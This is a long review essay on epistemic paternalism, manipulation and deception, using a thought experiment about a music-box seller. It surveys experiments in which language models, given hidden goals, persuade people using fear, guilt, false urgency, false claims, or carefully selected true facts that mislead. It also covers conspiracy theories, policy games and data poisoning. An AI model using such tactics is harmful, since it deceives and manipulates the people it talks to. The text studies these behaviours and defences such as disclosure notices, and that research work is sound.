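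If accuracy were all that mattered, it would often be acceptable to withhold true evidence from people who would misuse it. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended some practices of this kind, calling them "epistemic paternalism". His main example was the courtroom, where judges may keep hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from the jury to get a more accurate verdict, without asking the jurors whether they agree. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* gives the school curriculum as another example, since other people decide its contents without consulting the students.

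Suppose the rest of the evidence makes a defendant 30% likely to be guilty, and a past conviction should double the odds, which makes the correct probability 46%. If a juror would multiply the odds by ten, she would reach 81%, so hiding the conviction and leaving her at 30% keeps her closer to the correct figure. But if she would only triple the odds, she would reach 56%, and hiding the conviction makes her less accurate. Hiding it helps here only if she would multiply the odds by more than about 3.9. A judge deciding whether to hide the conviction therefore needs to know both how much it should change the odds and how badly the juror would misjudge it.

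Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that people can't be left to fix such mistakes themselves. They overestimate their own reasoning, so each thinks only other people need help. Someone else may therefore be justified in interfering.

The usual objection is that a speaker who hides relevant evidence violates the listener's autonomy by deciding for her what she should take into account, even if the conclusion is true. *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial kind of power over what others believe. People have trouble noticing when someone misuses this power, because the missing evidence would have alerted them.

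Ahlstrom-Vij replies that such interference doesn't violate personal autonomy, and treats it as a separate question whether there is a specifically epistemic kind of autonomy that it could violate. Respecting someone's wishes about evidence doesn't always mean giving them more of it. A patient may not want to know about a medical condition, and a doctor who insists on telling her also overrides her choice to make her beliefs more accurate.

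Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, objects to paternalism without appealing to autonomy. People use the same evidence to think about many questions, so hiding it to correct one belief can distort others. For example, a juror who doesn't know about a past conviction may wonder why the police suspected this defendant at all, and wrongly conclude that they had a grudge. A paternalist would have to foresee such effects to be justified, and Joshi thinks people rarely can.

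Paternalists also differ in whether their choice of what to withhold depends on the conclusion it supports. A rule against mentioning past crimes applies to guilty and innocent defendants alike, so the jury can still reach either verdict. A science communicator who hides only the studies that cast doubt on their own view has chosen the audience's conclusion in advance. The audience ends up with a true belief if that view is correct, but if it is wrong, the communicator has hidden the evidence that could have corrected both the audience and themselves.

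## Tests on the method: reasons, openness and endorsement

The lucky propagandist gives his learner a true and useful belief, but many people would still object to his method. Several tests therefore concern how a sender changes a learner's mind. The criteria are whether she reasoned her way to the belief, whether the sender influenced her openly, and whether she would endorse the result on reflection.

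### Engaging reason

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but can't convince her with reasons. He could exaggerate the advantages of his proposal, make her feel guilty, nag her, or convince her that her friends will reject her. People call all of these manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common. In most theories, manipulation is a way of bypassing reason, a kind of trickery, or a kind of pressure.

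On the theory that manipulation bypasses reason entirely, none of Irving's tactics counts, though subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. A looser version of this theory counts every non-rational influence, including dressing up for a job interview. On the trickery theory, a manipulator gives someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. This covers exaggeration but not nagging, which can work on someone who sees the situation clearly. The pressure theory covers nagging but not quiet deception.

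*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion by AI systems into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may explain the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame a client about her body.

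They also distinguish the harm in how a sender persuades someone from the harm that results. Rational persuasion can have bad results if people lack important information. For example, someone might follow good advice about feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a similar definition. In rational persuasion, people change their minds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately circumvents or weakens their capacity to reason, and the researchers count this as a harm even if the attempt fails. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and prohibits such techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

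### Misleading a perfect reasoner

These definitions have trouble with a sender who misleads by choosing true evidence. Suppose both buttons on the device work, and a misleader shows only A to a learner who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and expects an ideal teacher. She becomes certain that only A works. Given what she assumes about the sender, this conclusion is correct, so nothing has bypassed her reason. The misleader even needs her to reason well, because a naive learner would have kept the probability that only A works at 1/2.

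One reply is that the misleader misrepresents information by presenting part of a lesson as the whole. This seems right, but it requires a test for when a selection of true facts is a misrepresentation. Fact-checking is not enough, because a statement can be technically true and still mislead people. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "pragmatic distortion" and points out that it passes simple fact-checks.

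Some philosophers have dropped the idea that manipulation must bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Moti Gorin's view that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo's view that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons. Both views fit the misleader. But "reasons" can mean several things. The learner has a good reason to believe "only A" given what she knows, although the facts give her a better reason not to.

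In other cases a sender does exploit a mistake in reasoning, and we can calculate the size of the mistake. Suppose a seller picks one working function at random, gets A, and demonstrates it three times. The repeats add no information, so a learner who knows how he chose should give "only A" a probability of 2/3. If she mistakes the repeats for three separate random draws, she will give it 8/9. Her error accounts for the entire difference of 2/9.

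Good teachers also repeat themselves, but often to correct a learner's errors. A learner who changes her mind too little after each piece of evidence may need to see the same proof twice to reach the belief it supports. This suggests checking whether repetition brings the learner's final belief closer to the one a perfect reasoner would have reached from the same evidence, as the teacher's does, or moves it further away, as the seller's does.

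### Indoctrination

Philosophers of education have long debated a similar question about schools. They have proposed that indoctrination differs from teaching in its content, its methods, the teacher's aim or its effect on the pupil. Content is a poor test by itself, because a teacher can drill a well-supported theory into pupils as dogma. Methods are hard to judge because parents and teachers have to instil some beliefs before children are old enough to weigh reasons.

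In 1972 Ivan Snook proposed that teachers indoctrinate if they intend their pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. Others, including Thomas Green and Harvey Siegel, paid more attention to how the pupil holds the belief, especially whether the pupil would revise it if given good reasons. On this view, a parent who teaches a toddler that stealing is wrong need not be indoctrinating, as long as the child later learns to examine the belief.

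The device shows how a sender could make a belief resistant to evidence without disturbing the learner's reasoning. Suppose a learner is 99% sure that only A works. She thinks that if B works, it will play a tune on every press, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 1% chance on each press that a phone next door will play the tune. When she presses B and hears a tune, her belief in "only A" falls to about 50%. After a second press and a second tune, it falls to 1%.

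Now suppose the sender has told her that a phone next door plays a tune whenever anyone presses B. If she accepts this, she expects the tune whether or not B works, so hearing it gives her no evidence about B. However often she presses B, she stays 99% sure that it does nothing. She is still following Bayes' rule, but because of what the sender told her, the tune can no longer correct her belief.

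By this test, the lucky propagandist doesn't indoctrinate a learner who can still press B and change her mind. An ideal teacher may do worse if the learner becomes completely certain, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of exactly 1. Teachers who want learners to stay open to correction should therefore leave them a little doubt, even when teaching the truth.

### Whether influence has to be hidden

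Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation is intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other fact.

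By this standard, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps shoppers think about their choice. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it influences people who don't notice it. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation may still be justified if it does enough good.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulation can be open. People who are being guilt-tripped often know it. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, adds that people sometimes cooperate in their own emotional manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. But a teenager may openly nag a parent for a phone, and the nagging may work.

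Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative. Klenk points out that a nurse assisting in an operation affects the patient without the patient noticing, but doesn't manipulate them.

If manipulation can be open, something other than secrecy must separate it from persuasion and coercion. Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about whether their methods reveal reasons to the other person. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because the earlier word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. A teenager who nags is indifferent to whether the parent sees any good reason to buy the phone. On this view, the lucky propagandist is also a manipulator, since he would show A whether or not it was good evidence.

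### Disclosing the selection policy

For a sender who chooses evidence, openness can be turned into a formal test. Tell the learner the sender's selection policy, let her update again, and see whether her belief survives. If σ is the sender's actual policy and σ′ is the policy the learner assumed, the test compares:

P(h | d, σ′) with P(h | d, σ)

This test doesn't require the teacher to have disclosed anything. A child rarely knows why a teacher chose one example over another, but the lesson passes if it would have worked just as well had the child known.

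In the first four rows of the table below, the learner starts at 1/2 and expects an ideal teacher. The last two rows are for the music-box seller's customers, who start at 0.3 and believe he shows A on 3/7 of two-function devices.

| What the sender actually does | Belief in "only A" after seeing A | Belief after learning the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal teacher: shows B whenever it works | 1 | 1 |
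| Careless teacher: shows B 81% of the time when it works | 1 | 0.84 |
| Picks a working function at random | 1 | 0.67 |
| Misleader: always shows A | 1 | 0.50 |
| Committed persuader: keeps to the announced policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uncommitted seller: always shows A | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The ideal teacher passes and the misleader fails. The lucky propagandist also fails because, like the misleader, he always shows A, even though his learner's belief happens to be true. The committed persuader passes because his customers already know his policy, but a seller who breaks his commitment fails.

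The test measures how far the learner has misjudged the evidence, regardless of the sender's motive. A teacher who has never discovered B always shows A, so she gets the same result as the misleader. The test also does little to detect pressure. A teenager can announce that they will nag until they get a phone, and the parent may still give in.

Real people may not use what they learn about a sender as well as Bayes' rule requires. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure on 488 people who asked for advice from an AI system that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some participants saw notices that identified the system's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives and explained how they might work. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the system's objective than those of people who saw no notices.

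This supports using disclosure as a defence, but it is weaker evidence for using disclosure to tell teachers from manipulators. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative system, so the results don't show whether similar notices would have reduced the influence of an honest adviser too. Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that disclosure alone can backfire, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

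Disclosure may even be used to manipulate people. Klenk discusses Wang and Franke's argument that explaining how an algorithm works can make behaviour that benefits its operators seem normal. A music-box seller who prints his policy on every box might similarly lead customers to think that all honest sellers choose demonstrations this way. The selection-policy test would miss this, because it checks only what customers believe about the device.

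### What the learner would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes judging influence by what people would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where they have been given all the available information relevant to a question and enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices.

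Suppose a learner gives "only A" a probability of 0.5 and would endorse 0.7 after studying everything available about the device. A demonstration that raises her probability to 0.8 isn't deceptive, because she is now 0.1 away from the value she would endorse, and she started 0.2 away. A demonstration that raises it to 0.95 is deceptive, because it leaves her 0.25 away.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because they don't require people to draw the right conclusions. Tarsney wants to avoid a standard that would let AI developers or regulators decide what people ought to believe. Hiding a vaccine's side effects might bring some people closer to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, so the accuracy test could favour it. Tarsney's test would still count it as deceptive if those people would be more worried after seeing all the information and thinking it over.

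The definition doesn't require the sender to intend anything or to hide the influence. The misleader's demonstration is therefore deceptive even if the device's manual is available and says that B plays a tune, and so is the same demonstration by a parent who forgot about B. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based only on behaviour miss what is distinctive about strategic deception and include simpler, less dangerous forms.

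Berger's alternative definition of deception uses generalised beliefs and desires, which are any internal states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do. A strategic deceiver believes that a claim is false, wants someone else to believe it, and acts in a way that it believes will bring this about. The misleader meets these conditions, and the forgetful parent doesn't. A parent who hides the tune only to get a quiet evening may not meet them either, if she has no wish for the child to think that B is broken. But the causal-game definition counted her as a deceiver.

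### Who decides what the learner sees

The available information on a disputed question may fill a library, so whoever puts semi-ideal conditions into practice has to decide what is relevant and in what order to present it. That person is also choosing evidence for someone else, and could mislead by the same methods as any other sender.

Tarsney suggests using AI systems to add context to other AI systems' statements. If the law required this, he would want very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for instance through feedback from a random sample of the population. Random sampling would prevent a company or party from choosing who gives the feedback, but the people sampled could still share the prejudices of their society.

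The standard is also laborious to apply directly, because an evaluator would have to compare people's beliefs before a message, after it, and after a thorough investigation. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single AI model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model.

A deeper problem is that the definition can count a true statement as deceptive when the listener has been indoctrinated. The learner who thinks that every tune comes from a phone might remain 99% sure of "only A" even after seeing all the evidence. A friend who truthfully convinces her that B works would then be deceiving her, because he moves her away from the belief she would endorse. Tarsney could reply that the available information would include recordings made far from any phone, or evidence that the sender made up the story. That may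 be enough to correct many people's beliefs, but the definition can't guarantee it because it doesn't assume that people reason well.

Asking people for their consent has a similar weakness. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest asking social media users how much time they want to spend on the platform next month. They also mention asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change. Someone who asks to learn mathematics and is later glad to have learned it has endorsed the influence both before and after it happened. But people who have been successfully indoctrinated are also likely to approve afterwards, so approval means more if people gave it before the sender changed their minds.

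### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features. They discuss how to measure each one in an AI system:

- **Incentive:** changing people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve its objective.
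- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they otherwise would have been.

An incentive to change people's beliefs can't be enough to make a system manipulative. A program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has that incentive, and would be useless if it didn't act on it. A system may also fail to act on an incentive, or may influence people by accident while trying out random actions.

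Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but researchers don't agree on how to detect it. One approach is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. For example, an employer could pay the music-box seller the same wage however many boxes he sells. If he then starts showing B whenever it works, he was probably choosing demonstrations to sell boxes. But a teacher would also change her demonstrations if they stopped informing the learner. The test can therefore show that a sender has an aim, but it has to be designed carefully to show what that aim is.

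Requiring intent could also exclude systems that influence people in ways nobody planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever leads to the most purchases. The algorithm may end up using methods that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that such unplanned manipulation may be an even greater threat than deliberate manipulation with AI.

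Carroll and colleagues argue that when a person knows about an influence, it is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. By this definition, an open guilt trip would be coercion if the person didn't assent to it, even if they remained free to ignore it.

Whether an influence is harmful depends on what it is compared with. A recommendation algorithm's effect might look good compared with a random feed and bad compared with a rival's algorithm or no feed. People also change over time without being manipulated, so a change in someone's beliefs isn't a harm in itself.

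Incentive and intention do little to separate teachers from misleaders, because both have a reason to change the learner's belief and plan how to do it. Covertness and harm separate the ideal teacher from the misleader more clearly. The forgetful parent has no incentive or intention to mislead, but the child is unaware of the omission and may miss out on the tune. The committed persuader has an incentive and an intention but hides nothing, and the harm depends on whether the comparison is with no evidence or with full disclosure.

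### Eight cases compared

The following table applies the outcome and method tests to eight senders. "Tracking" means that the sender's target follows what the sender believes to be true. "Reason" means that the learner draws the correct conclusion from what she knows and assumes. "Openness" means that she would keep her belief if she learned the selection policy. "Endorsement" refers to what she would believe in semi-ideal conditions.

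| Sender | Accuracy | Tracking | Interest | Reason | Openness | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal teacher | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Careless omitter, who forgets to show B | Fail | Pass | Depends | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lucky propagandist, when only A works | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| False simplifier, who teaches Newton's theory as exact | Depends | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly | Depends |
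| Designer of an idealised training set, who leaves out borderline cases | Partly | Pass | Pass | Depends | Partly | Partly |
| Misleader, who hides B to sell a music box | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Committed persuader | Pass on average | Fail | No change | Pass | Pass | Pass on average |
| Data poisoner, who adds false examples to a spam filter's training data | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

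A spam filter doesn't endorse anything, so for the data poisoner the last two tests have to depend on what the filter's owner would think. The poisoner passes the reason test because the filter applies its learning rule correctly to bad data. Almost every sender in the table passes that test, because they all work by supplying evidence. The test is more useful for judging shaming, nagging, and repetition that exploits a learner's mistakes.

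The tracking and openness tests together separate the cases best. The ideal teacher passes both. The misleader, the lucky propagandist and the data poisoner fail both, even though the propagandist passes every other test. The careless omitter passes only tracking, which fits the ordinary view that she made a mistake but didn't manipulate anyone. The committed persuader passes only openness.

Neither test is enough alone. With only the tracking test, a learner couldn't tell a reliable teacher from a well-meaning one who often leaves things out. The committed persuader wants the same action from his customers whatever is true, but the openness test alone wouldn't distinguish him from the teacher.

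The cases of the false simplifier and the designer of the idealised training set remain disputed because their lessons support some beliefs better than others. A pupil who learns that her teacher simplifies should stop thinking that Newton's theory is exact, but can still trust it to predict the path of a ball. Someone who learns that they were trained only on clear-cut examples can keep sorting new ones in the same way, but should be less confident about borderline cases. The simplifier and the designer could both pass the openness test in full by saying what they have simplified or left out.

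The persuader is harder to classify because telling people more about his policy changes nothing. His evidence lowers the average probability that customers give to the wrong hypothesis from 0.42 to 0.30, so by that measure their beliefs move closer to the truth. But the share who choose correctly stays at 70%.

On Klenk's view, the seller is probably a manipulator, because he chooses evidence for its effect on sales rather than to show customers what they have reason to do. But he can't be wholly indifferent to reasons, because rational customers would ignore uninformative demonstrations.

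The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sophie Gibert's argument that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If so, the question would be whether the receiver is entitled to a neutral selection of evidence, rather than whether the sender manipulates. The answer may depend on whether the sender is a public prosecutor or a music-box seller.

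## What has been measured in language models that teach and persuade

These tests are easy to apply to an imaginary music-box seller because the example states his policy and motives. Nobody can look up the selection policy of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have to infer it from what the model tells people, then measure what those people believe or do afterwards. No single experiment has covered all six tests, so it matters which test each result addresses.

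### Working out what a learner is missing

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (April 2026), Harootonian, Ho and colleagues gave 12 language models a teaching task from an earlier study of people. A learner travels down a map of circles joined by lines and collects the points in each circle it reaches. The learner knows only some of the lines and takes the best route it can find among them. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one line.

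The Bayes-optimal teacher uses the route to infer which lines the learner doesn't know. It values revealing a line x at:

U(x) = Σ P(K | route) × [V(K + x) − V(K)]

K is a set of lines the learner might know, and the sum runs over all such sets. V(K) is the number of points on the best route through the lines in K, so the term in brackets is the learner's gain from finding out about x.

Suppose the learner passes through circles worth 5 and 4 points and finishes at one worth 0, although another line leads from the 4 to a final circle worth 2. A learner who knew that line would have taken it, so every K that explains the route excludes that line, and revealing it will certainly gain the learner 2 points. A teacher could instead follow a rule of thumb and reveal the line whose ends are worth the most. Here that is the line from the 5 to the 4, which the learner has already used, so revealing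 it gains nothing.

Some people doing this task worked out what the learner was missing, and others relied on rules of thumb. Harootonian and colleagues typically ran each model 30 to 40 times and fitted the same formulas to its choices. The Bayes-optimal formula fitted most models best, but a few, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, used different strategies on different runs, much as different people do. The researchers suggest that people use a simpler rule when it seems good enough because reasoning about someone else's knowledge takes effort, and that it may not take a model the same effort.

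An exercise that improves human teaching did not reliably help the models. Before teaching, people marked three lines they thought the learner didn't know, which made them better teachers even after the exercise stopped. The models also marked sensible lines, but their later teaching was generally no better, and some taught worse. A model can apparently list what a learner is missing without using the list to decide what to teach.

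The score is the learner's expected gain in points as a share of the largest possible gain, which makes it a version of the interest test. The models could reveal only real lines and were instructed to help, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it stood to gain from the learner's mistakes. The good fit also doesn't prove that the models represent what the learner knows, because a model could have learned a shortcut from routes and points to good advice.

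### Working out what to withhold

Someone who can tell what a learner is missing can also choose what to withhold. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested whether language models can do this with a game called MindGames. A persuader discusses three policy proposals with a target, a simple program that picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, based on the facts it knows. The target knows five of the nine relevant facts and at first prefers proposal C. Learning two of the missing facts would move it to A, the persuader's favourite, but learning all four would move it to B. The persuader can't lie, so to win it must reveal the right facts and withhold the others.

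In one game, the target dislikes fast AI development and likes public trust. If the target hears that option A slows development and option C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If it also hears that option B slows development and increases public trust, it chooses B.

A persuader who wins has therefore led the target to a choice it would reject if it knew everything. This fails Tarsney's endorsement test by design, so the success rate measures skill at selecting true facts for the persuader's benefit. The target may still end up better off than it would have been with C. As with the prosecutor's judge, whether the persuader served the target's interests depends on whether we compare the target's choice with the one it would have made with no evidence or with all of it.

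In the easier version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of these games, and people won 22%. In the harder version, the persuader has to ask, and the target answers questions but volunteers nothing. People won 29% of these games, while o1-preview's success rate was 11 points lower and not clearly above chance. On average, o1-preview revealed more than two facts in its first message, while people revealed about half a fact. Some people never won and others won every time, a split like the one among human teachers.

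In February 2026, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. Some of these people played a role with assigned preferences, and others acted on their own opinions:

| Target | What the target knows and wants | Human persuaders won | o3 won |
|---|---|---|---|
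| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own opinions | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own opinions | Shown | 54% | 94% |

Although o3 almost never won against the program when it had to ask questions, it persuaded people playing assigned roles at least as well as human persuaders did. It asked them very few questions and gave them plenty of facts. It doesn't seem to have won by making them irrational, because they never chose worse, by their assigned preferences, than the program would have with the same information. They may have volunteered information that the program did not. When two proposals suited them equally, they may also have chosen the one the persuader wanted, while the program always kept its first choice.

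The results for people with their own opinions are less certain. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of all the games in that experiment because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences they had inferred from a survey.

MindGames and the map task test different abilities, so their results need not conflict about whether models can reason about other minds. In the map task, the evidence about the learner is already available, while in the harder version of MindGames the persuader has to look for it. When Moore and colleagues made o1-preview choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, it won 80% of the harder games, though they ran only 20. This suggests that its main difficulty was thinking to ask. The follow-up used a version of o3 from April 2025, so newer models may ask more readily.

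### Manipulative tactics and their effects

MindGames gives the persuader little chance to use threats or flattery. Other experiments give a model a hidden aim and let it choose its methods. Smith and colleagues reported one in October 2026 that tested warning notices, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the adviser. People's beliefs moved towards the model's objective by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without the notices and 3.3 points with them.

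This is close to a direct measurement of openness, and it suggests that most of the adviser's influence depended on people not knowing what it was doing. It isn't an exact measurement because the notices began partway through the conversation, so they may have prevented new influence as well as undoing earlier influence.

The notices also drew on unusually good information, because before each reply the adviser wrote a plan naming any tactic it was about to use. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A warning system without access to such plans would have trouble determining when to issue a notice.

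Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulative tactics separately from their effects. In March 2026, they reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or one between two food supplements. A third of them read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent information or deceive anyone in the other half.

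The researchers counted eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's policy views or willingness to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing views, but no better at reversing them. On supplements, it was better at reversing them.

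Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views, while maligning other groups correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, since a model may turn to fear or guilt because someone is already resisting. Effects on people in India also differed from those on people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The frequency of the tactics measures how the model tried to persuade people, and corresponds to the test of whether a sender engages people's reason. The changes in belief measure how much the model influenced people, but not whether that influence was good or bad. The researchers randomly chose which side the model would promote, and the funds and supplements were fictional, so a change of mind didn't bring anyone closer to the truth about a real product.

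Someone who hides the device's tune by showing only button A uses none of the eight tactics. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 tests of deception in language models and found that this gap is common. All of the tests covered false content, but only 18% covered omission. Three touched on misleading people with true statements, and none made it the main subject.

### True claims and false conclusions

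An experiment on conspiracy theories does measure what a model can achieve with mostly true statements. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI system could reduce belief in such theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, examined whether the same kind of conversation could also increase it. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually with permission to lie:

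| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |

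An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the change in people's belief roughly measures the change in their accuracy. Depending on their instructions, most of the models could raise or lower accuracy by similar amounts. People did not seem to notice a difference in quality. In the first two studies, which used GPT-4o, they rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

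When GPT-4o had to use accurate claims, its ability to promote the theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try. It often began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did try, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, even though few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues think it picked out suggestive facts and left out their context. A rule against false statements therefore helps, but doesn't prevent a model from misleading people.

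One model, GPT-5.2, resisted instructions to promote conspiracy theories. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and average belief fell by 14 points. These results are consistent with a model that follows the truth whatever its instructions, but a model that opposed every conspiracy theory would have produced almost the same results, since nearly all the theories were false. A fairer test of whether the model tracks the truth would include theories that turned out to be true, such as the Watergate cover-up.

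After a model promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. This drop can't be attributed to disclosure alone, because participants heard the corrections at the same time.

### Whether persuasive models are less accurate

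The largest of these experiments concerned political opinions, which often can't be compared with an agreed truth. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, July 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults who talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers applied the accuracy test to more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average. This fits o3's success in persuading people after asking very little about them. A persuader with enough material can apparently succeed without knowing anything about the listener, whereas a teacher who knows nothing about the learner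 may choose useless examples.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to focus on information lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup. The combination would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 6. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, or between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

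The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. In the conspiracy experiment, however, GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting the theories when it had to be accurate. The results could both be right if falsehoods matter more when there is little true evidence to offer, since a political position usually has some good arguments behind it while a false theory may have few.

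A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained. This is at best weak evidence that people endorsed their new views. They had time to think, but some may have kept a new opinion because they never heard the other side, and others may have lost theirs because they forgot the conversation.

### AI tutors

A student can give the right answer because the tutor has just supplied it. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark that tries to exclude such cases. In 100 of its 354 tasks, a model tutors a simulated student who has a misconception that the tutor can't see. The student's replies earn credit only for reasoning the tutor didn't provide, so agreeing with the tutor or repeating an explanation earns none. Green and Siegel had a similar concern, since they judged teaching by how a pupil comes to hold a belief.

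The 17 models in the evaluation were generally good at choosing a teaching step when they were given all the evidence. In one task, two students have each scored 3 out of 10. One has failed the same problem five times and needs help. The other has improved from 0 by using hints and correcting mistakes, and should continue with work at the same level. The models did less well when they had to adapt over a whole conversation. The students were simulated by a language model, Qwen3-Max, so these results don't establish how much a person would learn.

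Harootonian and colleagues cite two studies with real learners. In a randomised trial, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains in mathematics equal to those from help written by human tutors. In a 2026 review of 88 studies, Yuhong Shi and colleagues found overall evidence that language models improve performance and engagement, but also concerns about their reliability and about students relying on them too much.

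Measures of how much people learn correspond to the interest test, as long as the learners have a use for the material. Unlike scores from simulated students, they can show how an AI tutor compares with other teaching available to people. But a test given soon after a lesson can't show whether the learning lasts, and someone who relies on a tutor too much may do well only with its help. Test scores also don't show whether students would have noticed if the tutor had taught them something false.
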